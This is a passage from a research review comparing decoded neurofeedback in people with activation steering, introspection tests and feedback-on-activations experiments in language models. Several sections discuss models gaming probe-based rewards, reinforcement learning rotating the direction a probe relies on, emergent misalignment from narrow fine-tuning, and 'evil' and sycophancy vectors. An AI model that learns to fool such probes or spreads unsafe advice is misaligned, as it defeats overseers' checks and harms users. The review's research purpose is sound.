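The rates are not strictly comparable. Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent responses, which strong steering often produces, and the best layer for detecting an injection in Qwen differed from the best layer for naming it. Qwen had only 30 control trials, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%.

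Trials without an injection can't show whether steering makes a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lederman and Mahowald therefore asked the steered Qwen other questions to which the answer should be no. At many layers, it reported an injection in a different model as often as in itself. Even at one of the better settings, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than that, so some ability to detect them remains after allowing for this bias, but the raw rates exaggerate that ability.

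Naming the injected concept seems to be separate from detecting the injection. When Qwen named a specific concept incorrectly, it guessed "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Putting the right word into the model's earlier reply improved naming more than detection. Naming also became much rarer when the researchers stopped steering before the model began its answer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On this account, a model gets the name right because steering makes it more likely to write that word, whether or not it detected anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that detection and naming in Gemma depended on largely different parts of the network, which supports the distinction.

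Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found signs that models have more information about the injected concept than this account allows. They injected one of nine concepts while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed an earlier part of the conversation, and later asked the model about it. The model's answer carried 0.61 bits of information about the injected concept, or 1.05 bits with a more encouraging prompt. Perfect identification would give about 3.2 bits. Lederman and Mahowald object that the experiment does not clearly separate recognising a concept from being more likely to say its name.

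A model's reports about itself also depend heavily on its training and prompting. Qwen detected only 0.3% of the earlier injections by default. The rate rose to 39.9% when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points. In Gemma, removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 11% to 64%. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether there was one or not. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that a vector has had no effect inside it.

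A correct "yes" may not show that the model detected an injection either. Singh and colleagues point out that in Lindsey's design, the model's state is also unusual in every trial with an injection. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with nothing added to its activations. Four models with downloadable weights often reported an injection in these trials too, even after the researchers had explained the difference between an injection and a prompt. The researchers could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, whose activations are not available outside Anthropic.

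Singh and colleagues argue that accuracy alone could not settle the question. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew longer than usual could detect injections reliably without representing anything about the model's own states. It would also print the same message for a vector that made the model more honest and one that made it more deceitful.

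## Language models given feedback on their own activations

In decoded neurofeedback, people have to find the target pattern themselves, a step that steering skips. A few recent experiments give this task to language models. Researchers compute a score from a model's activations, print it in the conversation and instruct the model to raise it. They add no steering vector and leave the weights unchanged, so the model can learn only from the text of the conversation. Some models raised their scores considerably when they could choose their own words, but the scores barely changed when the models had to repeat a fixed sentence.

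### Learning from labelled sentences

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on short first-person sentences describing acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations over the words at one layer and measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction. They labelled sentences above the median 1 and the rest 0. One direction came from a probe for morality. The others were principal components of the activations, ranked by how much of the variation each explained.

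The model then read up to 256 sentences with their labels. The researchers told it that each label was a score of its own internal activity, but not which direction the score measured. It then did one of three tasks:

- In the reporting task, it predicted the label of a new sentence.
- In the explicit control task, it wrote a new sentence that imitated one of the labels.
- In the implicit control task, it received the same instruction, but the researchers replaced its reply with a sentence chosen at random. They then checked whether the activations on that sentence had still moved towards the requested label.

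Models could do all three to some extent, and more examples helped. In explicit control, activations along the morality direction differed clearly between the two labels, and Llama 3.1 70B sometimes pushed them beyond the values that ordinary sentences produced. Control was generally stronger in larger models and later layers. Implicit effects were much smaller and close to zero in early layers.

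Li and colleagues also checked whether a prompt moved its target direction more than other directions. On average it did for targets up to the 32nd principal component, but not for the 128th or the 512th. They concluded that models can control a space of between 32 and 128 dimensions, far fewer than their activations have. But prompts that targeted one of the early components usually moved it less than prompts that targeted other directions. If the models had used the labels to locate a direction, the labels for that direction should have moved it most.

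The procedure also lacks a central feature of neurofeedback. The model made one attempt at control and received no score for it, so it could not learn by trial and error.

### Succeeding without access to the activations

Suppose the sentences labelled 1 describe kind acts and those labelled 0 describe cruel ones. A model can imitate label 1 by writing another sentence about a kind act, as could anyone who read the conversation. The model's activations will then score as moral because the sentence is about kindness.

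The task needs to require privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that outsiders lack. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, illustrate the idea with a thermometer. If someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the reading when you wake, you can say correctly whether you have a fever, but so can anyone else who sees the reading. They tested whether four models could report their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence. The models judged their own temperature no better than other models did.

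Singh and colleagues applied this standard to the reporting task. They shuffled the morality labels before training the probe, which produced an arbitrary direction unrelated to morality. The model's accuracy at predicting labels based on this direction fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common answer. This result alone doesn't rule out access to the morality direction, because a model might have access to only some directions. Their other test is stronger evidence against access. Simple classifiers that saw only the model's input representations of the words, before any layer had processed them, predicted the labels based on the first principal component as well as the model did, so the text contained enough information to do the task.

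The researchers chose the sentence in the implicit task, but this may not avoid the problem. A model preparing to write something kind may still carry traces of that plan in its activations when someone substitutes another sentence. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, and Lindsey raises the same possibility.

An experiment by Lindsey shows that a model's activations can change while its text stays the same. Lindsey told Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their activations matched the vector for that word more closely than when they were told not to think about it. In Opus 4.1, promising a reward for thinking about the word had a very similar effect. The match had disappeared by that model's last layer, so it had almost no influence on the text. Models can therefore have some control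 over their activations while writing a fixed sentence, at least when the prompt names the target, which people in decoded neurofeedback are not told.

### One sentence, fifty turns

Aoki and colleagues fixed the model's reply and hid what was being scored. They told the model that it was playing a "score maximization game" and had to reply with the same sentence every time. After each reply, the model saw a score from 0 to 100, which was a probe's estimated probability that the activations belonged to a positive sentence, a morally acceptable action or a true statement, depending on the dataset. Someone reading the whole conversation would see the same sentence repeated with different scores and could not tell which property was being scored.

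The researchers ran 50 turns for each of about 250 sentences per dataset, in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen3 models, with probes at five depths. The sentiment dataset used neutral sentences so that scores could move either way. Each sentence went through three kinds of session: one where a higher probe output earned a higher score, one where a lower output did, and one where the scores were random. After every turn, the researchers also asked the model to judge the sentence, for example as "negative" or "positive", and kept the answer out of the conversation that followed. These judgements test whether behaviour changes along with the representation.

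For sentiment at the middle layer, the probe output and the share of sentences that the models called positive both rose over the 50 turns in all three kinds of session, even when the scores were random or the models earned more by moving the other way. Some other feature of the session, such as the growing length of the conversation, must have caused most of the rise. The random scores were essential because, from the first kind of session alone, one would have concluded that the models had learned to induce a positive representation and that their judgements had followed.

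Aoki and colleagues therefore compared the two opposite scoring rules at the final turn. They made 120 comparisons, half on the probe output and half on the judgements, and 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction. The table breaks these down using their published results for each combination of model and layer.

| Dataset | Combinations | Probe output changed as rewarded | Judgement changed as rewarded | Both changed |
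|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 20 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Morality | 20 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Truth | 20 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 60 | 24 | 21 | 12 |

If the two measures were unrelated, both would change in about eight of the 60 combinations, so 12 is only weak evidence that they are related. Seven of the 12 came from one model, Qwen3 8B. In another nine, the judgement changed but the probe output did not move in the rewarded direction. The published p-values imply that it moved reliably in the opposite direction in four of these nine, and in at least 11 of the 60 combinations. The scores clearly influenced the activations, but often not in a way that would have earned more points.

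The feedback scores may explain some of the changes in judgement. Once a model has drifted towards the positive side, it receives high scores under one rule and low scores under the reversed rule. High scores resemble praise, and a conversation full of praise could make "positive" a more likely answer even if the model has no control over its activations. That would fit the concentration of significant results in the sentiment dataset. Showing some models high scores regardless of their activations would test this.

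The effects were also modest, all below 0.5 as measured by Cohen's d for the probe output and Cohen's h (a measure of the difference between two proportions) for the judgements. Aoki and colleagues call this small, although an h just below 0.5 could mean that the share of sentences judged positive rose from 50% to almost 74%.

Keeping the scoring rule secret does not seem to explain the models' limited success. When the researchers repeated the experiment and explained that a probe computed the score from the model's activations, only 38 of the 120 comparisons were significant. The largest d for the probe output was 0.25. At that effect size, a randomly chosen session that rewarded higher output would have about a 57% chance of producing a higher output than one that rewarded lower output. However, the researchers did not tell the models which property the probe detected, so the models still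 had to infer it from the scores.

The probes averaged about 73% accuracy on new sentences, so a higher score is only weak evidence of the intended representation. Poor decoders cause the same problem in human experiments.

### Comparison with outside writers

Fixing the sentence prevents a model from succeeding through word choice, but it can't show whether word choice caused the earlier positive result. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* by letting one model write sentences and computing the score from another model's activations.

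They distinguish three ways a score could move as instructed. A model might learn from the conversation which sentences score well, use access to its own activations to choose sentences, or change how it processes a sentence, regardless of who wrote it. An outside writer has no access to the scored model's activations, so if such access helps a model choose sentences, the model should be able to move its own score more than an equally skilled outsider can.

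Five models took turns as writer and as the model being scored, in all 25 combinations. The writer produced a sentence of 10 to 20 words, saw the score and tried again, for 20 turns. The researchers asked for a high score in half of the sessions and a low score in the other half. They used 42 kinds of score. Six came from probes for sentiment, morality and truth, and most of the others measured properties chosen to be hard to guess from the words, such as how sharply the activations change direction from one word fragment to the next. The researchers scaled each score so that 100 points covered nearly the whole range of ordinary sentences.

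Guessing was hard. In one session, Qwen3.5 27B scored 78 when it wrote about an ancient library full of secrets, then 21 when it wrote about a mysterious artifact that whispered ancient secrets.

By the last turn, Gemma 4 31B had moved its own scores an average of 24 points in the requested direction, compared with sessions that showed random scores. Qwen3.5 27B had moved its own by 11 points, and the average shifts for the other three models were within one point of zero. But Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts.

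To make the comparison fair, Baldelli and colleagues had to allow for differences in skill and for some models' scores being easier to move than others'. They predicted the effect of writer W on scored model S as

effect = m + a(W) + b(S)

Here m is the average effect across pairs of different models, a(W) is how much better or worse than average the writer is, and b(S) is how easily the scored model's activations move. The estimates of all three exclude sessions in which a model wrote for itself. If m is 5 points, the writer adds 12 and the scored model adds 2, the predicted effect is 19 points. A model with privileged access should exceed the prediction when it writes for itself, but none of the five models did so significantly.

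The weak writers, Mistral Small 3.2 and OLMo 3.1, could not move any model's scores, including those of Gemma and Qwen. Gemma and Qwen had the same instructions and scores in their context while processing these writers' sentences, so if their success had come mainly from changing how they process text, their scores should have moved here too. Most of the 24 points therefore probably came from choosing the right words. This supports the objection to Li and colleagues' explicit control task, although the two experiments used different models and scores.

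### The fixed sentence in ten models

Baldelli and colleagues then ran 30-turn sessions, inserting the same sentence as the model's reply at every turn of a session. They used 40 sentences and the same 42 scores, and doubled the number of models to ten. Because the models wrote nothing, two sessions with the same sentence and instructions could differ only in the numbers displayed.

They measured control by comparing real scores with random ones under both instructions. The following invented figures show why both comparisons are necessary:

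| Instruction | Change with real scores | Change with random scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the score | +6 | +5 | +1 |
| Lower the score | +4 | +5 | −1 |

Under either instruction, this model's score rises five points for reasons unrelated to the feedback, and the model moves it one point in the intended direction. Comparing only the first and last turns would therefore suggest that it raised the score by six points when asked to and failed completely at lowering it. Subtracting the effect when lowering (−1) from the effect when raising (+1) gives a total of 2 points. The subtraction matters because real scores can shift activations the same way under both instructions, as happened in Qwen3 14B and 32B. Real scores are steadier than random ones, for example, and a model may process a steady series differently without controlling anything.

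On this measure, Qwen3.5 27B reached 1.8 points, Qwen3.6 27B reached 1.1 and Gemma 4 31B reached 0.4. The other seven models stayed within 0.2 points of zero. The free-writing figures are averages for one instruction, so Gemma's 24 points there would be equivalent to roughly 48 here. Gemma was by far the best at moving its scores by writing, but it lost nearly all of that ability when it could not choose the words.

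The effect in the two Qwen models is hard to dismiss as chance, since it appeared within a few turns, lasted for the rest of the session and was the same whether or not the prompt explained the score. But the two models are closely related, so the second is not a fully independent confirmation. Gemma's effect appeared only in the last turns, and at the end it was visible only when the prompt explained the score. None of the ten models had more than 32 billion parameters, and Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that bigger models might do better.

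This experiment did not measure the models' judgements or any other behaviour, and most of the scores had no known meaning to compare behaviour against. So even if the small shifts are real, they can't show whether a model's behaviour changes when it induces a representation in itself.

Random scores are also an imperfect control because, unlike sham feedback recorded from another person, they do not rise and fall like real feedback. Replaying a session's own scores to the same model would not work, because the same sentence and scores would produce an identical session. The researchers could have replayed scores from a session with a different sentence, but they considered any choice of sentence arbitrary. They cannot rule out that random scores affect a model differently when it is trying to raise its score than when it is trying to lower it. Reversing the scale, as Aoki and colleagues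 did, would be a useful further check. If a model is following the feedback, its activations should then move the opposite way under the same instruction.

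## How long a steered trait lasts, and training that makes it lasting

Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so none of its effect carries over to a new conversation once the operator stops adding the vector. Some of the effect can remain within the same conversation, because the text the model produced while steered is still in its context. Making a trait last across conversations requires training, and researchers have begun to use steering vectors for that too.

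### What remains after the vector is gone

The effect of steering can continue after the vector is removed, through the text already generated or through stored activations. If steering makes a reply begin with "Sorry", that word becomes part of the input for the next one, and a refusal becomes the likely continuation. The model also stores activations for every earlier word fragment, and attention takes a weighted average of them. A vector added at one word fragment changes that fragment's stored activations in later layers, and they stay changed.

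Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, stopped steering after one or five word fragments in four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They tested refusal of harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a maths problem. Brief steering often gave much of the control that continuous steering did, with less damage to general ability. They chose the steering strength separately for each duration, so stronger steering could make up for stopping sooner.

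A steered refusal could persist simply because the model has already written its opening words. The maths formats are a harder test, because the model writes out its reasoning before the final answer. But that reasoning may also carry traces of the steering, and Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments do not separate persistence through the written text from persistence by some other route.

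Other experiments show how much the opening of an answer or paragraph can matter. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), steering made "Let", a common start to a step-by-step solution, the most likely first word of Llama 3.1 8B's answer to a maths problem. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered a small Qwen3 model away from rechecking its work by adding the vector only at paragraph breaks. This shortened its answers to school maths problems by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Steering at a paragraph break can affect the whole paragraph that follows, although Vitenko repeated it at every break after the opening stretch.

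To isolate the effect of stored activations, researchers have to keep the text the same. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did this in the introspection experiment described earlier by applying the vector only while the model processed a fixed first exchange. The model rarely reported the injection by default, but did so far more often when the prompt included a document about AI introspection. Stored activations can therefore carry information that has almost no effect until a later prompt elicits it. The experiment tested reports about injected concepts, so it does not show that a trait such as rudeness would persist this way.

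Even while a model computes a single answer, the effect can depend on the vector staying in place until late in the network. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes tests on word tasks in a Qwen and a Llama model, in which researchers added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they waited until around layers 18 to 25 to subtract the vector.

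Stored activations can also work against steering. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, researchers used a system prompt to tell Qwen3.6 27B to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it the other way. Honesty scores peaked at about 80 when they steered both the prompt and the reply, but at about 50 when they steered only the reply. One explanation is that the stored activations from the unsteered prompt kept pushing the model towards dishonesty.

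Leaving the vector on does not guarantee a stable trait either. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports 20-turn conversations in which researchers steered Qwen3 8B towards one of five concepts throughout. With contrastive activation addition, the share of replies that were both fluent and on target fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck repeating itself. The share fell only from 93% to 80% with the paper's own method, and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt.

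### Recovery during a response

Models sometimes correct themselves while the steering vector is still applied. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, and steered them towards an unrelated topic throughout the response. They set the steering strength so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

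When steered, Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of responses, with phrases such as "wait, that's not right", and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart. In one example, the 70B model explained probability in terms of standing and lying positions, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and raised its score from 0 to 75.

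The model could correct itself by reading its own text, without detecting the vector. To check, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model with steering off. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in the matched steered condition. About 95% of its restarts led to a better answer, but only about half did under steering. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, and continued steering makes the correction harder.

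The researchers argue that the preceding text cannot fully explain how the model stays on topic after correcting itself. Under steering, continuations scored 30.4 for relevance when they followed an ordinary on-topic opening and 54.5 when they followed the model's own corrections. However, the researchers chose the correction episodes for their improved scores and did not select the other continuations this way, so selection could account for part of the gap.

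Instructing Llama to watch for going off topic raised its restart rate to 31.7%. Fine-tuning the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

These results concern steering that makes an answer obviously irrelevant. A flattering or rude answer can still be on topic, so the model may be less likely to correct it. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it would exclude cases where the model returned to the subject without comment.

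### How firmly the default character holds

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the helpful character that developers train into chat models. They had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted the average activations for these roles from the models' activations when answering as themselves. This gave a direction in each model's activations, and steering a model along it, away from the default character, made the model more likely to take on another identity. When told to act as an economist, a steered Qwen model said it had been born in São Paulo.

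Lu and colleagues conclude that training only "loosely tethers" models to their default character, although Zeng and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the character resists drift. Without any steering, models drifted from the default when simulated users were in emotional distress or pressed them about AI self-awareness, but stayed near it when helping with code or writing. Models further from the default after one exchange were also more likely to comply with a harmful request in the next (r = 0.39 to 0.52).

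It is less clear whether drift persists after the user changes the subject. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position along the direction, but only 10% of the variation in its change since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that the position depends mostly on the latest message. If so, a model might return to its default as soon as the subject changed. But messages in one conversation tend to be alike, so earlier messages could account for part of the effect attributed to the latest one. Switching abruptly from an emotional conversation to a coding question would be a better test.

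The researchers also found a way to limit drift, which they call activation capping. It replaces the activations h with

h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the direction towards the default character, scaled to length 1, and τ is a threshold. If h·v is at least τ, nothing changes, and if it is lower, the formula raises it to τ. The best settings cut harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four general tests. The researchers chose these settings using the same tests, so the benefit on new prompts may be smaller. Capping also has to stay on throughout, so it holds a character in place without making it more lasting.

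### Trait directions during training

Training can use directions that form early. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed four traits through 17 saved versions of OLMo 3 7B and found usable persona vectors after 0.22% of its initial training. These earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to those from the end of initial training, so they were recognisable but far from their final form. The similarity then rose steadily.

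Traits developed at different speeds. The effect of the "evil" vector levelled off after about 12 billion word fragments of training text, while humour had barely emerged by the end of initial training. Later training on example conversations weakened only the impoliteness vector, and training on pairs of better and worse answers weakened the evil and sycophancy vectors. Even so, vectors from early in training still steered the finished model. This suggests that later training made these traits harder to bring out without removing their directions from the model, although different directions can sometimes produce the same trait.

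### Using steering to train the weights

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that answers with high rewards become more likely. Developers can add a reward for a desired behaviour, but if the model almost never shows it, there is almost nothing to reward. Vector-steered policy optimization, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, introduced, uses steering to produce the missing examples:

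1. The model answers some questions, and a stronger model rewrites each answer to show more or less of the behaviour. The researchers build a steering vector from 200 such pairs.
2. For each training question, the model writes several answers at different steering strengths, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3.
3. Each answer earns a reward r = c + αβ, where c is the score for correctness, β is the steering strength and α sets how much the behaviour counts.
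4. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from r and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's "advantage".
5. The algorithm changes the weights so that the model, without the vector, becomes more likely to write answers with positive advantages and less likely to write the others.

Suppose α = 1, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. One group of answers might look like this:

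| Steering strength | Correct? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| −0.15 | No | −0.15 | −1.40 |
| 0 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.15 | No | 0.15 | −0.84 |
| 0.3 | Yes | 1.30 | 1.31 |

The training most strongly reinforces the correct answer generated with the strongest steering. The reward uses steering strength as a proxy for the behaviour, without checking whether the text shows it. If the vector had other effects, the model would learn those too.

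Zhang and colleagues used the method to make Qwen3 4B explain its answers at an expert or an elementary level. A judge model that was not used in the reward scored how expert the explanations were. Each cell below gives that score followed by the percentage of correct answers. MMLU-Pro is a broad multiple-choice exam, and MATH is a set of mathematics problems.

| Training method | Expert, MMLU-Pro | Expert, MATH | Elementary, MMLU-Pro | Elementary, MATH |
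|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 / 44.0 | 26.5 / 75.1 | 26.3 / 44.0 | 26.5 / 75.1 |
| Imitating a stronger model | 45.0 / 66.3 | 43.1 / 74.0 | 21.4 / 64.9 | 22.4 / 73.9 |
| Reward for the judged level | 30.6 / 63.5 | 27.0 / 75.2 | 25.8 / 60.1 | 24.3 / 73.7 |
| Written instruction during training only | 30.5 / 59.2 | 39.8 / 75.3 | 26.1 / 52.9 | 20.1 / 76.4 |
| Steering during training only | 64.3 / 75.4 | 46.1 / 83.6 | 12.4 / 73.7 | 19.9 / 84.5 |

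Steering had a clear advantage on MMLU-Pro but only a small one in explanation level on MATH. Rewarding the judged level directly achieved little, as expected if the model rarely wrote at the desired level by chance. The accuracy gains are not all due to steering, because correctness was part of the reward and other methods also raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

The method also helped the model resist a user's misleading suggestions, which is close to resisting sycophancy. Accuracy on questions that included such suggestions rose from 23.6% to 64.2%.

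The model's answers therefore changed, and stayed changed after the vector was removed. The change will last unless someone trains the model further. But Zhang and colleagues measured it on exam and mathematics questions, so their results don't establish a broad trait. We don't know whether a model that has learned to resist a wrong hint in an exam would also stop flattering users about their business plans.

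### Rewarding a probe's output

The closest counterpart to decoded neurofeedback is training a model's weights with a probe's output as the reward. *Features as Rewards* (2026) proposes this for factual accuracy. Researchers fit simple probes to detect whether a claim is correct, then reward a model for claims the probes score highly.

A rising probe score would not be enough to show success, because the model might have learned to represent false claims in a way that scores well, rather than to make fewer of them. This is a particular danger if the training algorithm can use gradients through the probe, which measure how each change in the weights would alter the score. The algorithm can then adjust the activations directly to raise the score without improving the text. If the score is only a reward attached to a finished answer, the algorithm has less information about how to do this.

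*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites research supporting this distinction, in which a probe fitted before training stayed largely reliable even when its score was used in training, provided that no gradient passed through it. The paper also cites Nabi's finding that reinforcement learning can rotate the direction a probe relies on, while a newly fitted probe remains as accurate as before. Researchers who refit their probe could therefore miss a change that would make the old one less reliable.

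A representation can also outlast the corresponding behaviour. After training, the models in *Honesty Is a Race* gave the same verdict every time, yet a probe built before training could still read information in their activations that their answers did not express. Researchers therefore have to check a model's claims to find out whether it has become more factual.

### Narrow training and broad change

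Fine-tuning a model on a single topic can change its character well beyond that topic. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained to give bad advice in one area starts giving it in others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far such changes spread in five models. They trained the models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports and tested them on topics such as cooking, cybersecurity and home repairs. They trained other models to be sycophantic about legal or medical questions.

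For each pair of topics, the rate of the behaviour on the training topic (p) predicted the rate on the other topic (q) through an approximately straight line:

Φ⁻¹(q) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With invented values of a = −0.5 and b = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice on the other topic 31% of the time. If it gave unsafe medical advice 84% of the time, the rate on the other topic would be 54%.

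The line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in all 14 main pairs of topics. Predictions for a model left out of the fitting were less accurate, accounting for a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy. Training for longer or changing the learning rate mostly moved models along the same line, so these settings limited the spread to other topics only by weakening what the models learned about the original topic.

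Sycophancy spread almost completely, occurring at similar rates on the training topic and on other topics. For unsafe advice, Mukherjee and colleagues reduced the spread by training only the last three layers. The slope b from medicine to home repairs was 0.37 with this method, compared with 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers. A developer could therefore teach a behaviour on one topic while limiting its effect on others.

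This is good evidence of generalization, because a judge model scored the answers themselves on topics absent from the training data. The change also needs no continued intervention. But the evidence covers only written advice, not what a model does when it acts on its own. The researchers also produced the change by training on examples of the behaviour rather than by inducing a representation.

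Steering experiments connect these broad changes to directions in the activations. Mukherjee and colleagues took the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations for unsafe and safe answers to the same medical questions, then added it to the original model's activations. In Qwen 2.5 14B, this produced unsafe advice on medicine and other topics, with the strongest effect at the middle layers. Zeng and colleagues could not build an "evil" vector from gpt-oss, but one built from a fine-tuned version worked in the original model. Some refusals remained in the original model's written reasoning.

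A single direction can therefore produce behaviour like that of the fine-tuned model, but fine-tuning may not work mainly through that direction. Unsafe advice spread less when the researchers fine-tuned later layers, and steering did not reproduce this pattern. Blocking the direction during fine-tuning would test this more directly. If unsafe advice still spread to other topics, the direction would not be necessary for that spread.

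## What the brain experiments can and cannot show about language models

If inducing a pattern of activity changes behaviour in people, it might work even better in language models, because researchers have far better access to the models' activity.

### The argument from brains to models

At its strongest, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. When people produce the brain pattern for a percept, feeling or disposition, their behaviour changes to match.
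2. The pattern causes the change, rather than money, expectation or activity elsewhere in the brain.
3. Language models also represent traits as patterns of activity that their later layers use.
4. Researchers can induce these patterns more precisely in a model than in a brain.
5. Therefore, inducing the pattern for a trait in a model should install the trait.

Researchers in both neuroscience and AI have made statements that support the idea that inducing an internal representation produces the corresponding trait. Parkinson (2021), in *Computational methods in social neuroscience*, writes that decoded neurofeedback "establishes that the induced response patterns caused the observed psychological outcomes". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes steering as a reliable way to change refusal, helpfulness and style, and as a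 way to test whether what a probe detects affects behaviour.

The human experiments support premise 1 only for the after-effects of training. Researchers mostly tested people after training, when nobody was asking them to produce the brain pattern. The little evidence about effects during induction is less supportive. People who produced the pattern for a colour they had learned to fear did not sweat more when their decoder score was high, and people who earned money for producing the pattern for tilted lines did not see any lines. Steering experiments usually measure behaviour while the vector is applied, so they test a different question from most of the human experiments.

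Parkinson's claim about causes (premise 2) is too strong. If researchers choose each person's target at random and behaviour changes only for that target, the training caused the change. But the target pattern may not have produced the change, because people could have earned the same score with a different pattern.

The premise that models represent traits as usable patterns is more plausible for some traits than for others. If the signal-to-noise ratio for a trait is low, the model may have no single pattern for it. Premise 4 is correct, but precise control helps only if researchers know which pattern to induce.

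Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. The human experiments changed ratings of particular faces or accuracy at particular angles. By analogy, one could expect inducing a representation in a model to change a similarly narrow response, but not to install a trait.

### Rewarding a pattern and adding one

| | Decoded neurofeedback | Steering vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pattern | The person produces it and earns money for a high score | The operator adds it to the activations |
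| Connections | Reward probably changes them | The weights stay frozen |
| Measurement | Coarse: each voxel pools very many neurons | Exact: researchers can read every activation |
| Target | Usually hidden from the person, who has to find it by trial and error | Known to the operator, so the model does not have to find it |
| Sample | Usually 8 to 24 people | Often hundreds of questions, but only a few models |
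| Time of the test | Minutes to months after training | Usually while the vector is in place |
| Outcome | Accuracy, ratings, sweating or brain activity | The odds of an answer, or a judge's score for a text |

The difference in connections matters most for predicting how long an effect will last. Shibata and colleagues describe decoded neurofeedback as reinforcement learning. Pooled scans from 73 participants support this, since activity in the ventral striatum and putamen, two regions that respond to reward, rose and fell with the size of the feedback disc. Training a model's weights on a probe's score is therefore closer to decoded neurofeedback than giving the model feedback during a conversation, which doesn't change the weights.

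The sample sizes of the brain and language-model experiments are also less different than they look. Asking one model a thousand questions, like testing one person a thousand times, gives a precise estimate for that model but little evidence about others. Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits, but in only two models. For conclusions about language models in general, that is a smaller sample than most neurofeedback experiments have.

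### Does the system use what a decoder can read?

Ritchie and colleagues use the term "decoder's dictum" for the inference that if information can be decoded from brain activity, the brain represents that information. They reject it because decoders are "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference between voxels that helps separate two conditions.

One of their examples applies to the 2011 neurofeedback experiment. Decoders can read the angle of lines from the primary visual cortex (V1), and other evidence confirms that cells there represent angle. But these cells form columns too narrow for a typical voxel to isolate. The decoder may be using slight imbalances in how voxels sample the columns, a bias linked to position in the visual field, or activity evoked by the edges of the striped patch. People in the 2011 experiment may therefore have earned money for producing a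 by-product of the representation. They improved only at the target angle, which suggests that training affected something related to angle, but the decoder's accuracy cannot show what it was.

*Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports a simulation in which a decoder recovered the binary form of numbers from their decimal features. A decoder can therefore succeed even when it expresses the information in a different code from the one the system uses.

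A link with behaviour is better evidence, but Ritchie and colleagues consider it insufficient on its own. In one experiment they describe, people judged shapes, and decoders could identify the category of shape from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex, a later area that responds to objects. Only the later area carried stronger category information when people answered correctly, which suggests that behaviour depended on the information there. Even then, the activity might be related to the information that guides behaviour without being that information. Ritchie and colleagues find it more convincing when a psychological model predicts behaviour from the arrangement of brain patterns. For example, people respond faster to pictures whose brain patterns lie further from the boundary between two categories, as a standard theory of decision-making predicts.

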